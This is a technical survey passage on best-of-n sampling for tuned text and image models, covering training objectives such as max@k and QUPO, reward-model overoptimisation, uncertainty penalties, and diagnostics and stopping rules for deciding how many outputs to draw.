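The break-even figure for tuning follows from a simple calculation. Suppose training takes $H$ processor-hours, generating an image takes $g$ seconds, and scoring it takes $s$ seconds. Best-of-$N$ from the base model then costs $N(g + s) - g$ seconds more per prompt than one tuned image. Tuning becomes cheaper after

$$M^* = \frac{3600\, H}{N(g + s) - g}$$

prompts. With Bhatnagar's timings, this gives the earlier figure of about 134,000 prompts for every 1,000 hours of training. A newer training method reportedly needs only about 90 hours on a faster processor. Even if each of those hours counts as three of the slower ones, the break-even point falls to about 36,000 prompts.

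Once the model is tuned, the compute used for training no longer counts. Best-of-16 then adds about 27 seconds of processor time per prompt with either the base or the tuned model. According to the automatic judges' scores, each additional correct result takes about 154 seconds with the base model and 275 seconds with the tuned model. On the prompts with new objects, where the tuned model already succeeds 92.8% of the time, each additional correct result takes more than 20 minutes.

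A system can reduce this computation by abandoning weak candidates early, but it is hard to know in advance when to stop and how many images to finish. On 87 development prompts, Bhatnagar found that pausing all sixteen images after 8 of 40 steps and finishing only the most promising one lost 1.2 points and used 31% of the computation. On the 398 test prompts, the same setting lost 7.2 points. Waiting until step 16 and finishing two images matched full best-of-16 with 53% of the computation, but Bhatnagar identified that setting only after seeing the test results. All these trials used the base model. A tuned model may need different settings, because early previews that look more alike are harder to rank.

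## Training changes meant to keep search useful

If search adds less to a tuned model because training has made its rare good outputs even rarer, training that rewards those outputs should make search useful again. If the cause is a reward model that ranks the highest-scoring outputs poorly, such training could worsen the problem, and the remedy would be a better reward model or more cautious use of its scores. Researchers have tried all of these changes, mainly to improve performance, but their results also help test the two explanations.

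### Training for the best of several answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score of single outputs. Suppose one policy's four answers to a question score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another's all score 0.3. Ordinary training favours the second policy, although best-of-4 would return an answer scoring 1 from the first and 0.3 from the second.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, instead train a policy to raise max@k, the expected highest score among $k$ outputs:

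$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le k} r(y_i, x)\right]$$

When every score is 0 or 1, max@k equals pass@k. The policy writes programs, and its reward is the share of a problem's tests that a program passes, so no learned reward model is involved. With a reward only for passing every test, and so no partial credit, GRPO training lowered the share of CodeContests problems the model solved at the first attempt from 21.1% to 9.2%.

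#### Estimating the gradient from a group

To raise max@k, the training algorithm needs to know how a small change in the policy's weights $\theta$ affects it. The probability of drawing a particular set of $k$ outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Differentiating the expectation then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le k} r(y_i, x)\, \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

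An update based on a single set makes all its members more likely, in proportion to the highest score among them. A poor output therefore gains from sharing a set with a good one. Averaging over many sets removes much of this luck. The algorithm draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, considers every possible set of $k$, and gives each output the sum of the highest scores in the sets that contain it, divided by the total number of sets. With the outputs sorted from lowest to highest score, this credit is

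$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1} r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \binom{j-2}{k-2} r_j\right]$$

The first binomial coefficient counts the sets in which output $i$ scores highest. Each later coefficient counts the sets that contain $i$ but in which output $j$ scores highest. A coefficient is zero when no such set exists.

With $k = 2$, four outputs that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 form six pairs. The lowest output belongs to three of them, whose highest scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These sum to 1.8, and dividing by the six pairs gives a credit of 0.30. The other three outputs, in order of score, get credits of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.40. Subtracting the group average of 0.33 leaves −0.03, −0.03, 0 and 0.07. Ordinary training would encourage the output that scored 0.6, because it beats the average score of 0.5, but max@2 training neither encourages nor discourages it.

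Training algorithms often save computation by updating the policy several times on one batch. After the first update, the outputs come from a slightly outdated policy. An exact correction would multiply the probability ratios between the new and old policies for every member of every set, which takes too long. Each ratio is close to 1, so Bagirov and colleagues replace the product with 1 plus the sum of the ratios' differences from 1.

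#### Results on programming problems

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model for writing code, on 2,490 CodeContests problems. For testing, they sampled 256 programs for each of 276 other CodeContests problems and for several separate benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench. The table gives the average share of tests passed by the best program. All the trained models in the table were updated three times per batch.

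| Training | CodeContests, 1 draw | CodeContests, 128 draws | LiveCodeBench, 1 draw | LiveCodeBench, 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| max@k, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

The CodeContests results fit the explanation that ordinary training thins the upper tail. Going from 1 to 128 draws adds 0.393 to the untrained model's score, 0.300 after one pass of ordinary training, and 0.348 after max@k training. Max@k training thus restored about half of the lost gain. But the max@k model scores 0.031 lower than the ordinarily trained model at a single draw and only 0.017 higher at 128 draws, so it is a worse choice for a developer who serves single answers.

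The evidence from LiveCodeBench is weaker. Ordinary training didn't lower the score at 128 draws on that benchmark. Bagirov and colleagues ran max@k training for only one pass, and four passes of ordinary training did better, but this doesn't show which method would do better with equal training. Their largest reported improvement, 3.7 points on a set of basic Python problems, is over another method that trains for best-of-n rather than over ordinary training.

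How a method estimates credit can matter more than its objective. One competing method has the same max@k objective but subtracts a different baseline from each output's credit. It scored only 0.647 on CodeContests at 128 draws, well below the untrained model. Four of the five tested methods that reward the best outputs scored below the untrained model there. Such a method may therefore fail because its training signal is noisy, even if the explanation about the upper tail is right.

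### Mixing several sampling budgets

Wang and Ying developed a similar method, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), for the composition prompts on which tuned image models fell behind their base model. It maximises a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k scores $B_k$:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{T} q_k B_k, \qquad q_k = k^{\alpha}$$

$T$ is the largest number of draws in the objective, and a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to large numbers of draws. With $T = 1$, the objective is the ordinary average reward.

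For each $k$, QUPO compares the sets that contain an output with the sets that don't:

$$a_i^{(k)} = \text{average best score in sets with } i \;-\; \text{average best score in sets without } i$$

The total credit is then

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{T} k\, q_k\, a_i^{(k)}$$

The extra factor of $k$ accounts for larger sets including each output more often. Subtracting the second average reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, since those sets don't depend on output $i$. At least one set must exclude output $i$, so $T$ can be at most 3 for a group of four.

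#### The credit for four samples

For $k = 1$, the output that scored 0.6 in the group of four beats the others' average of 0.467 by 0.133, so its credit is 0.133. For $k = 2$, the pairs that include it have best scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.667. The pairs without it have best scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which also average 0.667, so its credit is zero. For $k = 3$, the best scores of the sets that include it average 0.733, and the one set without it has a best score of 0.8, so its credit is −0.067.

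With $\alpha = -0.5$, the multipliers $k\,q_k$ are 1, 1.41 and 1.73. The total for this output is $0.133 + 0 - 0.115$, or 0.018. The same calculation for all four outputs gives:

| Score | $a^{(1)}$ | $a^{(2)}$ | $a^{(3)}$ | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.400 | −0.133 | −0.067 | −0.704 |
| 0.4 | −0.133 | −0.133 | −0.067 | −0.437 |
| 0.6 | 0.133 | 0 | −0.067 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 1.124 |

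Under ordinary training, the best output receives 75% of the positive credit. Under QUPO it receives 98%.

The table also shows why a mixture may work better than a single large $k$. The $k$ lowest-scoring outputs in a group always receive the same credit for best-of-k. If training used only best-of-16 with groups of 24 images, the 16 worst would all get the same credit. A mixture also includes terms for small $k$, which still separate mediocre images from terrible ones.

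#### Results on image prompts

Wang and Ying trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval prompts with groups of 24 images, $T = 16$ and $\alpha = -0.5$, then tested it on the harder GenEval2 prompts. In the table, Flow-GRPO is a version they trained with the same optimisation budget as QUPO, not the official release.

| Training | 1 image | 16 images | 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
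| Flow-GRPO | 0.219 | 0.479 | 0.647 |
| QUPO with $T = 1$ | 0.207 | 0.501 | 0.673 |
| Best-of-16 objective alone | 0.191 | 0.513 | 0.695 |
| QUPO with $T = 16$ | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.700 |

QUPO scores higher than the base model and Flow-GRPO at every number of images. Increasing the search from 1 to 128 images adds 0.505 to the base model's score, 0.428 to Flow-GRPO's and 0.471 to QUPO's, so QUPO recovers a little over half of the gain that Flow-GRPO loses relative to the base model. At 128 images, QUPO leads the base model by 0.015. It also led when one vision-language model picked the images and another judged them, although by a different amount.

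The version with $T = 1$ is a useful control because it uses the same training code but rewards only the average. It falls behind the base model at 128 images, which suggests that the objective causes the reversal rather than some peculiarity of Flow-GRPO. The control is imperfect because adding terms to the objective also makes the credits larger overall. In another test, Wang and Ying scaled the credits for $\alpha = -0.5$ down to a smaller fixed total. The score at 128 images stayed at 0.700, but the score for a single image fell from 0.229 to 0.209, almost the same as with $T = 1$. The benefit at 128 images therefore seems to come from rewarding the upper tail, while much of the benefit at one image may come from larger updates.

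With the total held fixed, raising $\alpha$ from −1 to 0 lowered the score for one image from 0.219 to 0.205 but raised the score for a search over 128 images from 0.692 to 0.701. QUPO also scored lower than the Flow-GRPO model on GenEval itself (0.88 against 0.91).

In two further tests, QUPO prevented a loss but did not produce a clear gain. On ConceptMix, a set of 2,100 prompts that combine visual concepts, QUPO scored 0.856 at 128 images, the base model 0.854 and Flow-GRPO 0.823. With BAGEL, the other image model on which ordinary training had caused a reversal, QUPO scored 0.718 at 64 images, 0.001 above the base model. In both tests, QUPO still scored higher than the base model at one image. The most cautious reading is that QUPO improves typical images and leaves the best ones about as good as before.

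These results are the best evidence that ordinary training can weaken search by giving too little weight to the upper tail, and they show that this is partly avoidable. Wang and Ying trained with at most best-of-16, but the benefit lasted up to 128 images. Extending $T$ to 23 didn't help further.

### Rewards with errors or little headroom

Both experiments trained on automatic checks rather than a model of human preferences. A preference model may give its highest scores to polished mistakes, and training that favours the highest-scoring outputs would then reinforce them. If the output that scored 0.8 in the example is such a mistake, QUPO gives it 98% of the positive credit instead of 75%. This training could restore the variety that search needs but also cause overoptimisation sooner.

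Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of outputs that all receive the same score. When a system has several rewards, its developer can at least shift effort away from those near their maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the batch average's position in the reward's range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. With $\gamma = 1$, a formatting reward at 95% of its range keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 50% keeps half.

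Adjusting the weights on several rewards during training raised accuracy in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons with a method that used fixed weights. Those tests averaged accuracy over sixteen answers instead of selecting the best, so they don't show whether the method helps search. It also doesn't help a developer with a single reward, because rescaling the only weight leaves the relative credits unchanged.

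### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

A developer who doubts the reward model's scores can change how the system selects answers without changing the policy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. They reason that a reward model makes its worst mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on, and that large batches contain more such answers. Their method assesses each answer separately, whereas Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism limits how strongly selection can favour any high-scoring answer.

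To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers take the internal representation $T(x,y)$ that the reward model's early layers produce for a prompt and answer. They train a second network, $P$, to predict this representation for typical answers from the policy. The prediction should be good for similar answers and poor for strange ones, so the adjusted score is

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{adj}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \| P(x,y) - T(x,y) \|^2$$

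where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training $P$ requires no correctness labels. A very accurate $P$ can be a disadvantage, because it may predict the representations of strange answers well too. In one comparison, larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones but led to slightly worse selections.

#### What happens as the number of draws grows

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Yu and colleagues trained $P$ on the policy's answers to GSM8K training problems, then sampled up to 512 answers to each test problem. They also tested the method on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct at the best number of samples and at 512.

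| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy there still fell 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as rising throughout. On the other two benchmarks, selection worked better without the reward model's scores. On BigBench-Hard, including the scores halved accuracy at 512 draws.

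The policy was the same in every row, so the falling accuracy can't come from lost variety. The results clearly support the explanation that the reward model causes the decline, at least for this reward model and these tasks. It is less clear what the penalty detects. The prompts required the final answer in a particular format, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that didn't follow it. Yu and colleagues say that most answers to the easier problems contained the right result, but not all of them followed the format. Some of the improvement therefore comes from choosing correctly formatted answers, which a much simpler check might also do.

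Their theory covers a simplified case in which the reward model scores familiar features correctly and makes errors only on unfamiliar ones. If those errors are independent of the true reward and have the same variance, ordinary best-of-n achieves about 71% of the possible gain at any number of draws. With a suitable penalty, the share approaches 100% as the number of draws grows. More draws never lower the true reward under ordinary best-of-n in this case, so the theory supports using a penalty but doesn't explain the declines in the table.

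Caution doesn't reduce single-draw quality, because it leaves the policy unchanged. It does require running another network on every candidate and choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$. On GSM8K, weights of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best, where 0 uses only the reward model and 1 uses only the penalty.

Deciding which answers should count as familiar is harder for a tuned model. If the developer trains $P$ on the tuned model's answers, any trick that training has made common will look normal and escape the penalty. If $P$ is trained on the base model's answers instead, it may penalise real improvements along with the tricks. The experiment doesn't settle the choice, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had been through general chat training but had not been trained against the reward model.

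### Renewing the reward model

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the tuned model's own answers and train a new reward model on them. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, gathering human preferences in successive rounds as the models improved. Those rounds changed the policy, the reward model and the amount of data together, so the improvement from one version to the next doesn't show how much the fresh answers helped.

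Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a more controlled test with a gold reward model. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters and used reinforcement learning to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

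Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, as expected if the old reward model had been scoring the new policy's answers inaccurately. For most versions of the method, the gains in gold score diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.

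Pooled data works better than the latest round alone, which makes it harder to tell whether the improvement comes from fresher comparisons or simply more of them. By the fourth round, a pooled dataset has 4,000 comparisons, while the latest round has 1,000, fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance. Much of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. Testing freshness alone would require training one reward model on 4,000 comparisons from four successive policies and another on 4,000 from the original policy.

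Restarting each round from the original policy was robust, but it discards earlier progress and limits how far optimisation can go. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Even if a new reward model stops rewarding a bad behaviour, the policy may rarely produce the alternatives it would need to learn a better one.

A developer who only wants better search can avoid this problem by keeping the tuned policy and using the new reward model to pick among its answers. Wolf and colleagues optimised by reinforcement learning, so their results support this only indirectly. Fresh comparisons could still plausibly help, because they would come from the same kind of answers that the reward model has to rank. The earlier bound on what preference data can support assumes pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't directly limit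 data from a policy that training has already improved.

The main cost of renewing the reward model is labelling. If two answers differ in true quality by only 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, annotators prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing that rate from chance takes roughly 1,500 judgements. Renewing the model is worth much more when the tuned model's answers differ noticeably in quality but the old reward model gives them nearly the same score. A developer can find out which case applies by asking people to compare a few hundred pairs of the tuned model's answers before paying for a full dataset.

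## How to test whether a system has reached a ceiling

A developer should find out what limits search before trying fresh preference data, a different picker or a higher sampling temperature, because each solves a different problem. The tests below all use the same pool of outputs. The early ones need only the reward model's scores, while the later ones need an independent judge and cost more.

### Draw a large pool and compute the whole curve

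The developer starts with held-out prompts, since a tuned model may score unusually well on prompts it trained on. For each prompt, the policy generates 64 to 128 outputs and the reward model scores them all. A test with 400 prompts and 128 outputs per prompt needs 51,200 outputs, as many as best-of-16 would generate for 3,200 user requests.

Like Gao and colleagues, Wang and Ying estimate the best-of-$n$ score for each prompt by averaging the highest score over every possible set of $n$ outputs from the pool. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools would equal the true expected score. A crude estimate of best-of-16 from a pool of 128 would take the highest score among the first sixteen outputs, which wastes the other 112 and depends on the order of the outputs. For a given prompt, the variance of Wang and Ying's estimate is at most an eighth of the crude estimate's.

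There are roughly $10^{20}$ ways to choose 16 outputs from 128, but sorting the scores makes the average easy to compute. Let $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(G)}$ be the sorted scores in a pool of $G$ outputs. Output $i$ is the best in a set of $n$ only if the other $n-1$ members all rank below it, and there are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such sets. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat B_n = \frac{1}{\binom{G}{n}} \sum_{i=n}^{G} \binom{i-1}{n-1}\, r_{(i)}$$

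For example, five answers to one prompt score 8.9, 9.3, 9.6, 9.8 and 9.9, which average 9.5. They form ten pairs. The lowest answer wins none of these pairs, and the others win one, two, three and four, so

$$\hat B_2 = \frac{1(9.3) + 2(9.6) + 3(9.8) + 4(9.9)}{10} = 9.75$$

A second draw adds a quarter of a point on average. The values for three, four and five draws can be calculated from the same five scores.

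The estimate gets less reliable as $n$ approaches the pool size $G$, because the possible sets overlap more, until at $n = G$ there is only one. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the number of draws the developer plans to use. Wang and Ying and Bhatnagar both compute error bars by resampling whole prompts instead of individual outputs, because a few unusually hard prompts can shift the entire curve.

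### Compare the maximum with the median

The gap between the highest and median scores among a prompt's sampled answers is a quick measure of how far best-of-n could raise the score above that of a typical answer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, plotted both scores for 1 to 100 answers per prompt, averaged over their training prompts. As the number of answers grew, the median stayed level and the maximum rose, so the gap widened. They interpreted the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning the model on its best answers.

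The median is a useful baseline because a few terrible outputs can drag down the mean. In the five-answer example, the maximum is 0.3 above the median of 9.6. If the lowest answer had scored 2 instead of 8.9, the mean would be 8.12, and best-of-5 would seem to gain almost 1.8 points over it. Most of that gain would come from avoiding one bad answer, and two draws are enough to do that. The gap between maximum and median would still be 0.3. If the scores are in Bradley-Terry units, the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the top answer to the median one 57% of the time.

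A small gap may come from the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each possible next token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 84% and 16% at 1.3. Over hundreds of tokens, such changes can make a batch of answers much more varied.

Touvron and colleagues found that tuning changed the best temperature for search. For a Llama 2 chat model tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest maximum reward when they sampled between 10 and 100 answers. They concluded that a developer with a limited compute budget has to readjust the temperature as training proceeds. A developer who keeps the old temperature could mistake its effect for a ceiling, so it is worth measuring the curve at several temperatures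 and comparing the results at the planned number of samples. The finding is about reward scores and doesn't show that people preferred the answers sampled at higher temperatures.

Retuning the sampler won't always help. Image models have a guidance setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Bhatnagar set it to 7 instead of the default 4.5, because 7 worked best for best-of-16 on separate development prompts. With a perfect picker, the base model needed 7.5 images at this setting to match one image from the tuned model, compared with 7.2 at the default.

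### Count the outputs that share the top score

For each prompt, the developer counts how many outputs tie for the highest score. If 32 of the 128 outputs score exactly 10, a batch of sixteen contains about four of them on average and at least one 99% of the time, so drawing more than sixteen adds almost nothing to the score. The gap between the maximum and the median can be misleading, because a median of 8 and a maximum of 10 suggest room for improvement even though a few draws are usually enough to reach 10.

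The developer also needs to check whether the tied outputs are really different. Different outputs tied at the top of the scale suggest that the reward model has reached its ceiling, while repeated copies of one output suggest that the policy has lost variety, whatever their score. Counting distinct final answers works for mathematics, and reading a few dozen tied outputs may be enough for chat. Near-ties need the same check, because a score difference of 0.001 may have nothing to do with quality.

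### Why the score curve can't settle the question

These steps describe the scores but give no evidence about quality. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the curve can change shape while the selected outputs stay the same.

Dividing each score's distance from 10 by 100 changes the five scores from 8.9, 9.3, 9.6, 9.8 and 9.9 to 9.989, 9.993, 9.996, 9.998 and 9.999. The gain from picking the best of five answers, measured against the average score, shrinks from 0.40 to 0.004, and the curve looks flat. But search still returns the same answer, so its true benefit hasn't changed. A flat curve shows that search has stopped working only if the top outputs have equal scores or are practically identical.

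A rising curve is no more conclusive. Suppose a judge finds that, of five answers, the lowest-scored and highest-scored are wrong and the middle three are correct. To calculate best-of-n accuracy, the developer keeps the answers sorted by score but replaces each score in the formula with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

| Draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 9.50 | 9.75 | 9.84 | 9.88 | 9.90 |
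| Accuracy of the selected answer | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The score rises at every step, while accuracy never improves and eventually falls to zero. If several answers tie, each gets the average verdict of the tied group, which has the same effect as choosing among them at random.

### Have an independent judge check the selected outputs

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it ranks good answers. Touvron and colleagues grouped their test comparisons by how much better annotators thought the preferred answer was. Their helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, 60.9% where it was slightly better, and 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. They argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. Near a ceiling, though,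 most pairs to be ranked during search are close in quality.

A second reward model is an easy way to check whether the main reward scores are drifting away from human preferences. Touvron and colleagues used one trained on a wider range of public preference data and saw no drift. They suggested that regularly updating the main reward model might have prevented it. They also compared their chat model with ChatGPT, using both their own reward models and GPT-4 as judges. Their model's advantage was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

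Automatic judges also need checking on the outputs that search selects, since selection concentrates the mistakes that a picker and a judge share. The check needs to include outputs the judge rejected as well as those it passed. Before the main comparison, a hand check of 50 images that both of Bhatnagar's judges had passed found all 50 correct, but it couldn't show how many correct images the judges had rejected. When people later examined every selected image, they found that the two-judge rule had rejected about 22% of the correct ones.

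A suitable test for a tuned model shows people two outputs for each prompt, one that the picker selected from a random batch of sixteen and one drawn at random from the same model. The outputs should appear in random order, with labels that don't reveal which came from search. Bhatnagar gave both images for a prompt to the same person, so that a strict or lenient labeller would affect both equally. For open-ended requests, people can choose the output they prefer instead of marking each as right or wrong.

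Small tests can easily miss the effect. Bhatnagar's original plan included a human comparison on only 80 prompts. In that comparison, best-of-16 from the base model was 1.3 points behind an image from the tuned model, with a 95% interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 points ahead. Across all 398 prompts, people found a gap of 5.5 points. The gain from searching a model near its ceiling may be even smaller. If verdicts on the selected and random outputs differ for 10% of prompts, estimating the gain to within 2 points takes about 1,000 prompts.

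If a reliable automatic check exists, the developer can use it to judge the whole pool and compute accuracy for every $n$. If accuracy rises with the score percentile up to a single peak and then falls, Gui, Shao and colleagues recommend stopping at the first $n$ where another draw no longer improves accuracy. They advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

### Compare the picker with a perfect one

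When answers can be checked, the developer can also measure how often a batch contains a correct output at all. If $c$ of the $G$ outputs for a prompt are correct, the all-subsets estimate becomes

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-c}{n}}{\binom{G}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of sets with no correct output. If two of the 128 outputs in a pool are correct, a random set of 16 contains at least one of them 23.5% of the time, so even a perfect picker would fail on this prompt more than three-quarters of the time.

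Let $A_1$ be the accuracy of a single draw and $A_n$ the accuracy of the practical picker. The share of the possible gain that the picker achieves is

$$\frac{A_n - A_1}{\text{pass@}n - A_1}$$

For Bhatnagar's base image model with sixteen draws, this share was about half. A low share means a better picker could help. If pass@n is barely higher than $A_1$, no picker can help much, and the developer has to change the policy or its sampling settings.

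Even a perfect picker is limited by the accuracy of the judge whose verdicts it uses. When Bhatnagar's automatic judges chose among eight base images, people found the chosen image correct for 69.8% of prompts. When people looked through the same eight images, they found a correct one for 79.1%. The second procedure is more lenient, but at least part of the difference probably comes from correct images that the judges missed.

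### From measurements to a diagnosis

No single measurement identifies the cause, but the combinations differ.

| Pattern | Diagnosis | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many different outputs tie at the maximum score, but an independent judge sees differences in quality among them | Scores at the top of the scale | Replace the picker with one that has a finer scale or compares outputs side by side; until then, stop adding draws once batches usually contain a tie |
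| Outputs are nearly alike, and a perfect picker barely beats a single draw even though many single outputs fail | Too little variety | Raise the temperature and repeat the test; if nothing changes, stop searching |
| Scores rise with more draws, but judged quality stays level or falls while a perfect picker does much better | A reward model that errs at the top | Replace the picker; until then, draw no more outputs than at the peak of judged quality |
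| An independent judge passes nearly every single output | Prompts that are too easy | Use harder prompts for the test, and stop searching on requests like the easy ones |
| Scores and judged quality both rise | No ceiling within the tested range | Keep searching while the gain justifies the cost |

Easy prompts and a lack of variety in the outputs both produce a small gap between the maximum and median scores, so the scores alone may not distinguish them. Judging the quality of single outputs can show which is the cause. If 98% of single answers are correct, their similarity hardly matters, but if 60% are correct and each prompt gets the same answer every time, the lack of variety limits what search can gain.

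The order of the remedies also matters. Raising the temperature gives the reward model more unusual outputs to choose from. If the model is reliable, this may uncover better answers, but if it gives high scores to polished mistakes, the search may find more of them. The developer should therefore judge the selected outputs again after any change in temperature, even if the scores have improved.

Different prompts can need different diagnoses. Bhatnagar compared the best of 16 images from the base model with a single image from the tuned model. People judged both methods 91.3% accurate on the 242 easier prompts, but the tuned model was 14.1 points ahead on the 156 hard ones, so the overall gap of 5.5 points described neither group. Grouping prompts by the results being compared can exaggerate such a split, because some prompts look hard only through bad luck. Bhatnagar therefore regrouped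 the prompts using results from a version of the base model that wasn't in the comparison, and still found the whole gap on the hard prompts. A developer can get similar protection by using half of each prompt's outputs to form the groups and the other half to measure accuracy within them.

The developer whose average is 9.5 may find that most prompts already get perfect answers, while a minority still benefit from search. Drawing sixteen answers for every prompt would then waste compute on the majority.

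### Choosing the number of draws for each prompt

The simplest stopping rule returns the first output whose score passes a fixed threshold. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a test of this rule with a verifier that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the rule used about two draws per prompt and was more accurate than an adaptive form of majority voting was at any sampling budget. A fixed threshold works only if a given score means the same thing on every prompt, which is plausible for a probability of correctness but not for a typical preference score.

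Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, derive a threshold for each prompt from the cost of a draw. They treat each output as a box that costs $c$ to open and contains an unknown reward, a setting known as Pandora's Box. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v - \tau, 0)] = c$$

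Here $v$ is the score of a new output. Another draw is worth its cost while the best score so far is below $\tau$, and the system stops once the best score reaches $\tau$. When the score distribution is known and the number of draws is unlimited, this rule gives the highest possible expected score after subtracting the cost of the draws.

Exponentially distributed scores make the calculation simple. If they have mean $\mu$, a new score exceeds $\tau$ with probability $e^{-\tau/\mu}$, and when it does, it exceeds $\tau$ by $\mu$ on average. Setting $\mu e^{-\tau/\mu} = c$ gives

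$$\tau = \mu \log\frac{\mu}{c}$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $c = 0.05$, the threshold is 3.0. Each draw has a 5% chance of reaching it, so the rule uses twenty draws on average. Halving $\mu$, which is also the standard deviation of an exponential distribution, lowers the threshold to 1.15 and the average number of draws to ten. The rule therefore searches less on prompts where scores vary less, as it should if training has moved most outputs close to a ceiling.

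In practice the system doesn't know the distribution. After a minimum number of draws, it estimates the upper tail from the scores above the median and sets the threshold somewhat high to allow for uncertainty, so it tends to draw too many outputs rather than too few. Scores also have different scales on different prompts. Kalayci and colleagues convert them to acceptance rates by comparing each score $v$ with an estimate $\kappa$ of the policy's 99th-percentile score for that prompt:

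$$\text{acceptance} = \min\left\{\frac{2e^v}{e^v + e^\kappa},\ 1\right\}$$

The acceptance rate is 54% for an answer 1 point below $\kappa$ and 95% for an answer 0.1 points below it. If all of a tuned model's answers score within 0.1 points of $\kappa$, further draws can raise the acceptance rate by at most 5 percentage points, so the rule stops early unless each draw takes very little compute.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the rule on 200 prompts from two public datasets, with four language models and two reward models. For target acceptance rates of 75% or more, the rule needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-n with a fixed n that reached the same rate. But the reward model both guided the search and measured the result, so the experiment doesn't show that answer quality stayed the same.

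*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on that point because it measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Its rule assumes normally distributed scores, updates its estimates of their mean and spread after each answer, and also tends to stop sooner when the scores vary little. With the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, the rule used an average of 6.5 answers per problem and reached 54.0% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32. With Grok-3-Mini, whose single answers were correct 89.0% of the time, it used an average of 5.0 answers and reached 94.8%, compared with 95.5% for best-of-32.

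Drawing one answer at a time saves compute but makes users wait longer. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) allow at most two batches. The system draws the second batch only if the best score in the first is below a threshold, which is lower when the first batch was slow. To use the same settings for every prompt, they replace each score with its percentile among the policy's answers to that prompt. Percentiles don't show how far apart the scores are, so near a ceiling the system can draw as many answers for a prompt whose answers score between 9.500 and 9.501 as for one whose answers score between 2 and 10. Jacobson and colleagues note that rewards that are comparable across prompts, such as estimates of correctness, can be used without this conversion.

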